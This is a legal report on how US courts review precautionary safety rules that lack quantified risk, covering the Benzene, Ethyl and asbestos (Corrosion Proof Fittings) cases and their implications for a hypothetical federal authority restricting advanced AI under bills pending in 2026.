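# Judicial demands for quantified risk and cost-benefit justification of precautionary rules

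## How courts review a precautionary rule

In United States administrative law, a precautionary rule is a restriction that a federal agency adopts before anyone has proved or measured the harm it guards against. Many safety statutes allow such rules because an accident may happen before there is proof of the danger. Regulated companies may still sue, and in throwing out or suspending some safety rules, federal courts have come close to demanding numbers. In 1980 the Supreme Court rejected a limit on benzene in workplaces because the agency had not shown that existing exposures posed a significant risk. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of a ban on asbestos products, largely because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not properly compared the ban with milder rules. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate toxic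 emissions from power plants, and in 2024 it suspended an EPA plan against smog that drifts across state lines because the agency had probably not explained the plan adequately.

Demands for quantified risk and cost-benefit justification are hardest to meet when the harm is a disaster that has never happened. If an agency restricts an activity because it might end in catastrophe, a company that loses money as a result may ask a court to strike down the rule for lack of proof. The agency has no accident statistics to show the judges, and if the rule works it never will. The problem is acute for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work, because nobody can reliably measure the catastrophic risk that critics fear from it. In this report, an "AGI authority" is a federal body with power to restrict the most capable AI systems and some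 protection from removal by the president. None exists, but the law that would apply to one is mostly old and settled.

### From statute to judgment

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, so its rule must first meet the test set by a statute, such as whether the rule is "appropriate" or the risk is "unreasonable". Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how federal agencies act, the agency then publishes a proposal, and anyone may comment. Companies submit cost studies and criticisms of the agency's risk estimates, while scientists and advocacy groups often argue the opposite. The agency responds to significant comments and issues a final rule with its reasons.

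A court judges a rule on the record, which is the studies, comments and explanations before the agency when it decided. Much of the outcome therefore depends on what the agency did before anyone sued. A government lawyer cannot defend the rule with a better study from outside the record, or with a good reason that the agency did not give at the time. An agency that sees an emergency can sometimes skip public comment for "good cause", but this leaves a thinner record.

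A challenger needs standing, which means a concrete injury, suffered or imminent, that the court can remedy. A company that must stop doing something profitable has standing almost automatically. Its case may take a year or more, so it will often ask at once for a stay, an order that suspends the rule while its legality is in dispute. JD Supra's *Universal Vacatur in Transition* quotes the APA as allowing interim relief "to preserve status or rights pending conclusion of the review proceedings". Judges consider whether the challenger will probably win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and where the public interest lies. The decision on a stay can settle the practical outcome for a precautionary rule, because if the danger is near, two years of suspension may cover exactly the period for which the agency wanted the rule.

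A company that wins outright usually wants vacatur, an order that cancels the rule. Section 706 of the APA directs courts to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that fails its tests, and courts have long read "set aside" to mean cancellation for everyone. Courts can also send a rule back to the agency for repair while leaving it in force, which is called remand without vacatur. The US District Court for the District of Columbia chose this remedy in a dispute over a sale of offshore oil and gas leases. In choosing between the two, judges weigh the seriousness of the agency's error against the disruption that cancellation would cause. An agency guarding against a disaster can readily argue that cancellation would be too disruptive.

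Even the power to vacate is in some dispute. In 2022 the solicitor general, who argues for the government in the Supreme Court, contended that a court may set a rule aside only for the parties before it. Chief Justice Roberts called that position "fairly radical", according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025). The Court later curtailed nationwide injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* but expressly did not rule on vacatur, and Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* describes courts that have continued to grant it. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that the logic of *CASA* permits vacatur only where an injured plaintiff cannot get complete relief without it. If that view prevailed, a developer that successfully challenged an AI restriction would be exempt from it, but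 the restriction would still bind the developer's rivals until they sued too.

### What the court tests

Bolinder (2026) insists that courts must settle whether the agency had legal authority before they review its reasoning. Courts ordinarily review that reasoning under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, which requires agency action to be reasonable and reasonably explained. The test's modern form comes from the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, which Pierce (2026) quotes as saying that an agency "must examine the relevant data and articulate a satisfactory explanation for its action". A rule normally fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, overlooked an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

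Pierce calls this version of the duty demanding, while Bolinder stresses that judges must leave even an unwise action alone if the agency has explained it and tied it to the statute's purpose. Both descriptions fit, because courts scrutinize the agency's reasons but are lenient about its conclusions. A challenger will therefore try to present a disagreement with the agency's conclusion as a gap in its reasons.

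Some statutes instead require substantial evidence, meaning evidence in the record that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. The APA reserves that standard for decisions made after a formal hearing, but Congress has extended it to ordinary rules under certain safety laws, including the one on workplace hazards. Antonin Scalia, then an appeals judge, argued in 1984 that on questions of fact the standard is the same as the ordinary test, but other courts have applied it more strictly. Neither standard requires scientific proof. If one study finds a hazard and another finds none, a court applying either standard will probably uphold a rule based on the first study if the agency explains why it discounts the second. If the agency never mentions the second study, the court may well strike the rule down.

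Until 2024 agencies also had an advantage on questions of law. Under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, a court that found a statute silent or ambiguous had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges preferred another. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may give weight to an agency's careful and consistent reading. Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin (2024), in *After Chevron*, caution against overstating the change, since *Chevron* applied only to ambiguous statutes. Courts still defer to an agency's factfinding and policy choices, which should include most predictions about danger. The Supreme Court also accepted that Congress may grant discretion on purpose, with a word like "appropriate" or by leaving a definition to the agency. One of its examples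 is a nuclear safety law that lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission define "substantial safety hazard". So if a statute allowed limits on AI systems that pose a "catastrophic risk", judges would decide how likely a catastrophe must be to count as a risk, unless Congress had clearly left that to the authority. The authority would still be mainly responsible for finding whether a particular system met the description.

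### Risk, uncertainty and the value of a statistical life

Economists often separate risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not, a distinction they usually trace to Frank Knight's work of 1921. Car crashes are a risk in this sense because they happen every day and an agency can count them, whereas uncertainty covers a kind of accident that has never occurred, in a technology that changes every few months. Much safety regulation falls between the two. Chemical regulators, for example, estimate the danger of small doses from the effects of large doses on animals or workers.

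Cost-benefit analysis, which compares a rule's advantages and disadvantages in money as far as possible, needs probabilities. To put a dollar figure on preventing deaths, agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 workers would each give up $100 a year in wages to lower their yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would give up $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. A rule that prevents five expected deaths a year then has benefits of $50 million, and if it costs $30 million, its net benefit is $20 million.

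Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and is meant to prevent a single disaster that would kill 100,000 people. At $10 million a life, the disaster would be a loss of $1 trillion.

| Cut in the yearly probability of disaster | Yearly benefit | Benefit compared with cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | ten times the cost |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | one hundredth of the cost |

The outcome depends entirely on how much the rule reduces the risk, which nobody knows. An agency can calculate the reduction that would just cover the rule's cost, here 1 in 1,000 (a break-even analysis), but that does not show that the rule achieves it. Using the $10 million figure to value the loss of a whole city is also somewhat strained, because the figure comes from people's choices about small risks to themselves.

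The APA does not explicitly require this calculation. Presidents since Ronald Reagan have required it for major rules by executive order, but the orders create no right that a company can enforce in court. A challenger must show that the particular statute requires it, or persuade the judges that the agency acted unreasonably by ignoring costs.

### AI restrictions in force in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the United States had no federal statute restricting the development of the most capable AI systems and no federal authority that could license it. States were legislating "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation", as Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Federal AI policy has rested mainly on voluntary company pledges and executive orders, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety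 law to Congress*. The administration's main moves against state AI laws were an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Binding law on AI developers comes from states such as California and Connecticut; in May, Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a milder law based on notices. The federal government does restrict exports of advanced chips, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report an interim rule of November 16 aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centers abroad. Those controls are a poor guide to how an AGI restriction would fare in court, because the export control statute exempts them from the APA's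 provisions on judicial review.

Several bills would change this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model's development or use if the Secretary found "an imminent catastrophic risk". One of the bill's two lead sponsors is now rewriting it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is the closest to a licensing bill. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence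 and require federal authorization to develop advanced models, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, but it remains in committee.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated its own draft, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to halt a model and no agency could suspend one by itself, according to Mehr News' *Anthropic's Effort to Intervene in AI Lawmaking*, a Persian-language relay of a Reuters report. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, with a threshold of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or injured. Under the FRONTIER Act, the House bill, the order would come first and the lawsuit afterwards. The burden of any court delay would therefore fall on the public under Anthropic's draft and on the developer under the House bill. Democrats take control of both chambers in January with Donald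 Trump still president, and Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

### Removal protection and the courts

Judicial review matters more when the president cannot dismiss the people who make the rules. The head of an ordinary agency answers to the White House, so companies that think a restriction absurd and citizens who think it too weak can both complain there. Protection from removal makes such complaints much less effective. Congress can still amend the statute, but it is slow, so courts are the main place where an outsider can force the authority to justify a particular rule.

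On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court sharply reduced Congress's power to protect agency heads from removal. Trump had dismissed two FTC commissioners without claiming any of the causes the statute required (inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance). *Trump v. Slaughter* upheld the dismissals and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent behind independent commissions. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates companies and brings lawsuits, and that those who exercise this power must be removable at will. An AGI authority that wrote and enforced rules would do the same kind of work. The Court left room for bodies that exercise no executive power, and perhaps for the Federal Reserve so far as it follows the tradition of the early national banks, but an AI regulator seems unlikely to fit either description.

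Proposals for an independent regulator persist. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants an independent AI safety agency, Crowell & Moring reports. After *Slaughter*, Congress could probably set fixed terms and expert qualifications for the agency's members, but could not keep them in office against the president's will if they held powers like the FTC's. Judicial review would then matter because, although a president could replace the whole leadership in a day, the new leaders would still need a reasoned record to change a rule already in force.

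## Proof of a significant risk in the Benzene case

Before the Supreme Court took up benzene, the leading case on precautionary rules concerned lead in gasoline. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an EPA order that refiners cut lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. The Clean Air Act let EPA regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". EPA could not show how much illness the lead from cars caused, because people also took in lead from food, some children ate flakes of old paint, and nobody could trace the lead in a person's blood to its source. But EPA knew that lead was poisonous in quantity, that the lungs could absorb it, and that cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. It concluded that the emissions presented "a significant risk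 of harm", particularly to city children.

Makers of lead additives and refiners argued that "will endanger" required proof that the additives alone caused actual harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright disagreed. He reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town and still leave it untouched, so a law against endangerment must let the government act before anyone is hurt. He also accepted that a lower probability of harm may be enough when the possible harm is greater. EPA could therefore judge the risk from incomplete and conflicting evidence, as long as its judgment had a rational basis. The court upheld the rule by five votes to four, after a three-judge panel had first struck it down. The Environmental Law Reporter took the close vote as a sign that judges still found it hard to review rules about future harm.

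### The benzene limit and the evidence for it

Four years later the Supreme Court reviewed a precautionary rule issued under a differently worded law, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Benzene is a liquid that manufacturers use in fuels, solvents, detergents and pesticides. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm.

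In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, the Benzene case, Justice John Paul Stevens (1980) detailed the costs of OSHA's rule. OSHA expected employers to spend about $266 million on equipment, roughly $200 million on first-year operations and $34 million a year after that. The rule would reduce benzene exposure for about 35,000 workers. The initial cost was $1,390 per worker in rubber factories, which could switch to other solvents, and $82,000 per worker in the refineries that produced benzene, where 300 workers would benefit. Many workplaces were already well under the old limit. Petrochemical companies reported that only 7 of their 496 exposed employees worked in air with more than 5 ppm of benzene.

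Nobody disputed that benzene could cause leukemia at high doses, but the evidence on low doses was thin. OSHA's research arm had studied two factories in Ohio and found seven leukemia deaths among 748 workers, when 1.4 were expected. It first reported that these workers had breathed 15 ppm at most. That figure came from a 1946 state report that described the air as "safe" when 100 ppm counted as safe, and readings at one of the factories had reached 1,000 ppm. OSHA eventually conceded that it could not tie the deaths to any particular exposure level. A study by Dow Chemical found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers exposed to 2 to 9 ppm, when 0.2 were expected. But the three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, Dow found no leukemia deaths among workers who had breathed far more benzene, and its researchers did not regard their result as proof.

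OSHA filled this gap with a general policy on carcinogens. If a substance was known to cause cancer at some dose, OSHA assumed that every dose carried some risk unless somebody demonstrated a safe level. Some scientists believed that a single molecule could start a cancer by damaging DNA. OSHA then read the statute as requiring the lowest limit that industry could meet without ruin. This policy made the evidence about 10 ppm almost irrelevant. In its notice to the public, OSHA asked whether 1 ppm was achievable, not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

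### From "safe" to "significant risk"

Five justices voted to strike the limit down, but they disagreed about why. Stevens wrote for himself, Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice Potter Stewart, and Justice Lewis Powell joined most of the opinion. Stevens's opinion is a plurality opinion, meaning the leading opinion on the winning side when no majority joins all of it.

The statute defined a workplace standard as a measure "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". A separate provision on toxic substances required the Secretary of Labor to choose the standard that best assures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm. OSHA relied on this second provision, but Stevens began with the definition. He observed that people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe, so "safe" cannot mean free of risk. He reasoned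 that a workplace is unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm, and that a rule can be necessary to make workplaces safe only if they are unsafe now. OSHA therefore first had to find that exposure at the existing limit of 10 ppm posed a significant risk and that a lower limit would reduce it. The provision on toxic substances applied only after that finding, to determine how strict the new limit should be.

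Stevens found support in the Senate debate of 1970, in which Senator Peter Dominick had asked whether employers would have to protect workers in Florida from mosquitoes. Congress then narrowed the bill from "any" harm to "material" harm. OSHA had also applied its own theory inconsistently. It required no medical tests where benzene stayed below 0.5 ppm, although by its own reasoning workers there were still at some risk. Stevens seems to have been troubled most by how much power the theory would give OSHA. The agency's research arm had listed 2,415 possible workplace carcinogens, and OSHA could have set the limit for each one as low as industry could bear, however small the risk. Stevens would not assume that Congress had granted such power without saying so clearly. His reasoning anticipated what the Court now calls the major questions doctrine.

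OSHA wanted industry to bear the burden of proving that a safe level existed. Stevens answered that the party proposing a rule normally carries the burden, and that Congress had shifted it in other laws, such as the one on pesticides, but not in the Occupational Safety and Health Act. OSHA therefore had to show by substantial evidence that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm of benzene presented a significant risk, and Stevens concluded that it had not tried to do so.

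OSHA had to show that benzene probably posed a significant risk. It did not have to show that any particular worker would probably get leukemia, or that benzene would probably kill anyone in a given factory. A risk can be significant even when each person's chance of harm is far below one half.

### Proof without a "mathematical straitjacket"

Stevens wrote that the test would not force OSHA to wait for deaths. It was not "a mathematical straitjacket", and OSHA was responsible in the first instance for deciding which risks were significant. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, he wrote, clearly would not be significant. But if regularly breathing gasoline vapor containing 2 percent benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well find the risk significant and act on it. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability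 or reach scientific certainty. It could make conservative assumptions, erring toward too much protection, if a body of reputable scientific thought supported them. It could also set a looser limit, require medical monitoring below it, and tighten the limit if the monitoring revealed a problem.

These concessions are hard to reconcile with the burden of proof. An agency can do without an exact figure, but it can hardly show that a risk is probably significant without some idea of its size. Stevens's two examples are a factor of a million apart, and he did not say where between them a risk becomes significant. Burger, who had joined the opinion, noted the difficulty in his own concurrence. Repeating Stevens's words, he wrote that the Secretary must quantify a risk enough to call it significant "in an understandable way", but added that what this means is "difficult to say". *The Significant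 Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances* (1981), a case comment in the Ohio State Law Journal, called the decision "lengthy and confusing".

A footnote by Stevens partly eases the agency's burden of proof. The agency needs substantial evidence that a certain level of risk exists, but whether that level is "significant" is largely a question of policy. Estimating the risk also involves policy when the data come only from high doses, because someone has to choose a model for extrapolating to lower ones. Suppose one respectable model estimates a 1 in 500 risk at 10 ppm, another estimates 1 in 50,000, and nobody can tell which is right. The concessions seem to allow OSHA to adopt the first model, which makes the burden fairly easy to meet. An agency with no respectable model would find it much harder to meet.

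Only three justices endorsed the part of the opinion that contains the burden of proof and the concessions, because Powell did not join it. Later courts have still quoted both as law.

### Two deaths every six years

The Benzene record did contain one estimate of the risk. A witness for industry extended the studies at high doses down to the exposures of the day and calculated that these would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a working life of 45 years, that is 15 deaths:

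2 deaths ÷ 6 years × 45 years = 15 deaths

15 deaths ÷ 30,000 workers = 1 in 2,000

This assumes that the same 30,000 people stay in their jobs throughout. If some leave and are replaced, the 15 deaths are spread over more people and each person's risk is lower. The choice of period also affects how alarming the number looks, since the risk in a single year is only 1 in 90,000.

Stevens did not say whether a lifetime risk of 1 in 2,000 was significant. It is half of his one-in-a-thousand example and half a million times his one-in-a-billion example. OSHA had rejected the estimate, partly because it distrusted the data and partly because it thought the statute required the most protective feasible limit even if the estimate was right. Stevens allowed that OSHA might have meant that saving two lives every six years was worthwhile in itself, but OSHA had not clearly found this, and the Court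 would not make the finding for it. The limit might therefore have survived on the same evidence if OSHA had explained it better, although the plurality expressly declined to say what findings the record could support.

The witness himself called his data "lousy" and the result "slightly better than a guess". He had assumed, among other things, that the quarter of the workers in the Ohio study whom the researchers could not find were alive and would never get leukemia. Justice Thurgood Marshall emphasized this in his dissent.

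### Powell, Marshall and unquantifiable risk

Powell thought OSHA did have a fallback argument, that the hazards it had described justified the expense. He found this argument too poorly explained to uphold, but he disagreed with the appeals court, which had wanted a numerical estimate of benefits. In his view, OSHA could rely on the weight of expert opinion if substantial evidence showed that no known method could produce a reasonable estimate. Powell would also have required a reasonable relationship between a standard's costs and its benefits, a question Stevens had left open. On the industry estimate, the new limit would have prevented at most one death every three years, at a recurring cost of about $100 million per death prevented in 1978 dollars, not counting equipment. OSHA could hardly have justified that cost using the values agencies now assign to a statistical life, though the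 estimate left out the other blood diseases that benzene causes.

Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, accused the plurality of inventing its threshold. He argued that Congress had written a specific and demanding provision for toxic substances, and that judges do not normally let a general definition override a specific command. Nobody in the 1970 debate had suggested that the definition limited OSHA's power, and the senators had addressed the concern about mosquitoes by changing the toxic substances provision itself. This is a strong textual reply. Stevens's answer, that the definition must have some effect, better explains why there is a threshold than why the risk must be "significant".

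Marshall objected that the plurality's test was impractical. Leukemia from benzene can take from 2 to more than 20 years to appear, and employers had been under the 10 ppm limit only since 1971, so direct evidence about low doses could not exist for years. In the meantime, workers would bear the risk created by the uncertainty. Marshall argued that any figure OSHA produced would rest on arbitrary assumptions, and that the test would either paralyze the agency or push it into misleading the public with a number it did not believe. Stevens replied that OSHA had never shown that an estimate was impossible and had declined to attempt one at least partly because it thought nothing short of absolute safety would do.

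The Court did not decide what should happen when an agency honestly tries to measure a risk and cannot. Marshall, who dissented, counted five justices who would let OSHA regulate in that situation, the four dissenters and Powell. Although that count is not a holding, it is some of the best support that an agency facing an unprecedented danger can find in the case.

### Rehnquist and the delegation of power

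Justice William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote against the limit on different grounds. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an agency without guidance. Rehnquist thought that "to the extent feasible" gave no guidance and called it "a legislative mirage", which each senator had interpreted as he liked. In his view, Congress had faced a hard choice between the costs to industry and the statistical possibility of future deaths, and had passed it to the Secretary of Labor. He would have struck down the provision as it applied to substances with no known or achievable safe level. Stevens shared the concern but used it more cautiously, as a reason to read the statute narrowly, and suggested that the law might be unconstitutional without a significant-risk requirement. Marshall thought this plainly wrong, because Congress can give an agency a definite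 instruction to reduce risks that nobody can quantify.

The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935, and it declined again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The challengers argued that Congress should have set a numerical cap on the charges that the Federal Communications Commission imposes on telecommunications companies to subsidize service for poor and rural customers. Six justices disagreed and kept the old test, under which Congress must supply an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy for the agency to pursue and boundaries on its power. Three justices dissented. A statute that required an AGI authority to prevent significant risks of mass casualties would very probably pass, even if it specified no probability. A statute that only required the authority to regulate AI in the public interest would be more vulnerable. Judges who disliked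 its breadth could still use Stevens's method, upholding the statute but reading a threshold into it.

### Cotton dust and the second benzene standard

Within a year of the Benzene decision, the Court took up the question of cost in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). Textile companies argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the costs and benefits of its limit on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease. The Court rejected the argument by five votes to three. The majority held that "feasible" means capable of being done, and that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by putting workers' health above every consideration except whether industry could comply. OSHA therefore has to show a significant risk to justify a toxic-substance standard, but it need not show that the benefits exceed the costs. The evidence on cotton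 dust was also far better than the evidence on benzene. In some mills the disease had affected as many as 30 percent of the workers in the dustiest rooms.

Meanwhile, OSHA started work on a new benzene standard. In 1986 the D.C. Circuit, in *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC*, described benzene's significant health risks as undisputed. OSHA issued the new standard in 1987, more than nine years after the first, and again set the limit at 1 ppm. This time it quantified the risk, estimating that 45 years of work at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and 45 years at 1 ppm about 10 per 1,000.

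| Estimate | Exposure | Risk of death over 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| Industry witness, 1977 | Actual exposures, often well below 10 ppm | At most 1 in 2,000 |
| OSHA, 1987 | Constant 10 ppm | About 1 in 11 |
| OSHA, 1987 | Constant 1 ppm | About 1 in 100 |

The industry figure and OSHA's figures measure somewhat different things, but the difference in exposure does not explain such a large gap. Much of the gap comes from the choice of data and assumptions, as Marshall had warned. OSHA has since treated Stevens's one in a thousand as a rough benchmark for risk over a working life, though he offered it only as an example. The risk remaining at 1 ppm was still ten times that benchmark, but OSHA stopped there because of feasibility.

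The Court's demand produced a better-supported rule, which suggests that OSHA could have done the work the first time. But the new rule set the same limit as the one the Court had struck down, and workers spent the nine years between the two rules under the old, higher limit.

### The loss of 428 limits at once

The test also made regulation slow. By 1988 OSHA had issued full standards for only 24 substances, and it calculated that at this pace it would need decades just to review the chemicals already in use. In 1989 it tried to catch up with a single rule covering 428 substances. The rule lowered 212 limits, created 164 new ones, and left most of the rest unchanged. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1992), OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year.

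Industry groups sued, and so did the AFL-CIO, a union federation that thought the limits too weak. In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck down the entire rule. It accepted that OSHA could deal with many substances in one proceeding but required separate evidence to support each limit. The overall total did not meet that requirement, because an average of fewer than two deaths per substance could conceal some chemicals that killed dozens and others that killed nobody. OSHA had generally not explained how serious the risk from each substance was.

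The Eleventh Circuit quoted Stevens's assurance that an agency need not calculate an exact probability. It then held that OSHA must provide "at least an estimate of the actual risk" from each substance and explain why that risk is significant. This is stricter than what Powell and the dissenters had said in 1980. In fairness to the judges, OSHA had claimed only that preparing estimates for the 428 substances one at a time would take too long, not that estimates were impossible for all of them. But a later court could easily quote the holding against an agency that cannot make an estimate.

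The court cancelled even the limits that nobody had contested. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning was "not incorrect" but the outcome "extreme and unfortunate", and that the unchallenged limits should have stayed in force. OSHA (1993) reported that the court had held back its order while the government considered an appeal. The ruling was not reversed, and the older limits returned. More than twenty years later, OSHA (2014) was still asking the public how to update them.

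The test can also justify a decision not to regulate a hazard more strictly. In 1985 the Secretary of Labor declined to lower the dust limit for cottonseed mills. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the medical experts agreed that this dust had biological effects similar to those of textile-mill dust, and all of them recommended medical surveillance of the workers. The Secretary nevertheless found too little evidence that the dust posed a significant risk which lower limits could substantially reduce.

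### The reach of the test under other statutes

The Benzene case interprets a definition in one statute, so it does not set a rule for every agency, and the APA contains no significant-risk requirement. *Ethyl* is the closer precedent for statutes that use the word "endanger". In 1977 Congress revised the Clean Air Act to follow *Ethyl*, allowing EPA to act on pollution that it can "reasonably" anticipate will endanger health. Other laws reverse the burden of proof and make the applicant prove safety.

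The lead and benzene cases differ mostly in the evidence and how each agency used it. EPA had itself read "will endanger" as requiring a significant risk, and the D.C. Circuit approved that reading. EPA then weighed the evidence on lead and judged that particular danger, whereas OSHA applied a presumption under which the size of the danger did not matter. An agency that assumed any conceivable catastrophe justified a ban would be in OSHA's position under either statute.

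The reasoning in the Benzene case can also apply to other statutes. If Congress told an AGI authority to adopt rules "reasonably necessary" for "safe" AI development, a challenger would cite the case, and a court would probably require a finding of significant risk. Even if the statute lacked those words, a rule against a negligible threat might be arbitrary and capricious. A government lawyer suggested this at oral argument in the Benzene case, and Marshall noted the possibility but left it open. Marshall also pointed to statutes that allow regulation only of an "unreasonable risk". Some courts had already read those words as requiring an agency to balance costs against benefits, which the Court refused to require of OSHA in the cotton dust case.

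## Comparing a ban with milder rules in Corrosion Proof Fittings

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, which covers most industrial chemicals, was one of the "unreasonable risk" statutes. In 1989 EPA used it to ban nearly all products containing asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral fiber. Breathing asbestos dust can cause lung cancer, scarring of the lungs, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. EPA had much better evidence of harm than OSHA had for low doses of benzene, but the Fifth Circuit still ruled against it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), mainly because EPA had not compared the ban with any milder rule.

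EPA announced its plans for the rule in 1979, appointed a panel that reviewed more than 100 studies, proposed several versions of a ban in 1986, and issued the final rule in 1989. The ban would take effect in three stages, from flooring and clothing in 1990 to pipe, shingles and replacement brakes in 1996. EPA expected it to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting (counting a future benefit as worth less than the same benefit today). The ban would cost $450 million to $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes.

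### "Unreasonable risk" and "least burdensome"

TSCA let EPA regulate a chemical if it had a reasonable basis to conclude that the chemical posed "an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". EPA then had to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". The statute listed the available measures, starting with a complete ban, followed by limits on particular uses, warning labels, record-keeping and disposal rules.

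Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, read "unreasonable" as requiring the kind of balancing that courts do in accident cases. Under this test, an agency may issue a rule if the severity of the injury, multiplied by its likelihood, outweighs the burden on manufacturers and consumers. He drew a stricter duty from "least burdensome". He read the list of measures as a ranking with a ban as the most burdensome, so a ban could stand only if no milder measure would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. TSCA also required substantial evidence, which the Fifth Circuit treated as a tougher test than arbitrary-and-capricious review because Congress had expressly ruled out that ordinary test for these rules.

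Much of the decision depends on the phrase "least burdensome" in the statute. Neither the APA nor OSHA's statute tells an agency to choose the mildest adequate measure. Without the phrase, the court could still have objected to EPA's evidence, but it would have had much less reason to demand a study of every milder option. Under a statute with the same words, an AGI authority that banned a model would have to show why testing, monitoring or a limited release would not be enough.

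The Fifth Circuit had already reviewed rules strictly under "unreasonable risk" statutes. In *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), it struck down a ban on a foam insulation that gave off formaldehyde. The commission had estimated a cancer risk of up to 51 in a million, largely from one experiment on about 240 rats. The court thought the experiment was far too small to support such an exact figure, because 20 more or fewer rats with tumors would have changed the estimate drastically. The commission lost because its measurement of the risk was weak, whereas the asbestos ban failed mostly for lack of comparisons with milder rules.

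### The missing steps between no rule and a ban

EPA compared only two situations, one with no new TSCA rule and one with no asbestos manufacture. The five options it considered in detail were all bans that differed only in their dates. It rejected warning labels and stricter workplace controls without calculating how many lives each would save or what each would cost. It also declined to compare the ban with workplaces that used the best dust controls already on the market, which made the ban look more beneficial than it was.

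Unless an agency studies milder rules, it cannot tell how much a ban's additional benefit costs. Suppose a ban would save ten lives for $100 million, and dust controls would save nine for $20 million. The ban costs $10 million per life saved compared with doing nothing, but $80 million for the one additional life it saves compared with the controls. These numbers are invented, but the challengers claimed that workplace controls could cut exposure from making and repairing brakes by as much as 90 percent.

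EPA reasoned that no level of asbestos exposure was free of risk, so anything short of a ban would leave some people in danger. OSHA had argued much the same about benzene. The court answered that Congress had not asked EPA to reduce risk to zero, and that EPA should have started with the least burdensome measure and worked upward, considering the costs and benefits of each. EPA also doubted that employers would obey workplace rules or that the government would enforce them well. The court did not accept this as a reason for a ban, because the government could instead improve enforcement. That reasoning is somewhat too simple, since an agency with few inspectors may have good reason to think that a ban is easier to enforce.

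### Dangers from substitutes

EPA had declined to assess how dangerous the replacements for asbestos would be. It reasoned that asbestos was a serious and well-known hazard, and that action should not wait until someone had measured the risk of every alternative.

Brakes were the most important product at issue. A study that EPA commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers found that many substitutes were not ready and might not be safe, especially as replacements in cars designed for asbestos brakes. One of its authors testified that extra deaths from skidding would probably outnumber the lives saved from cancer, though the study itself concluded only that more research was needed. EPA expected the highway safety agency to regulate the new brakes soon, but the court held that a possible future rule could not justify banning asbestos brakes now.

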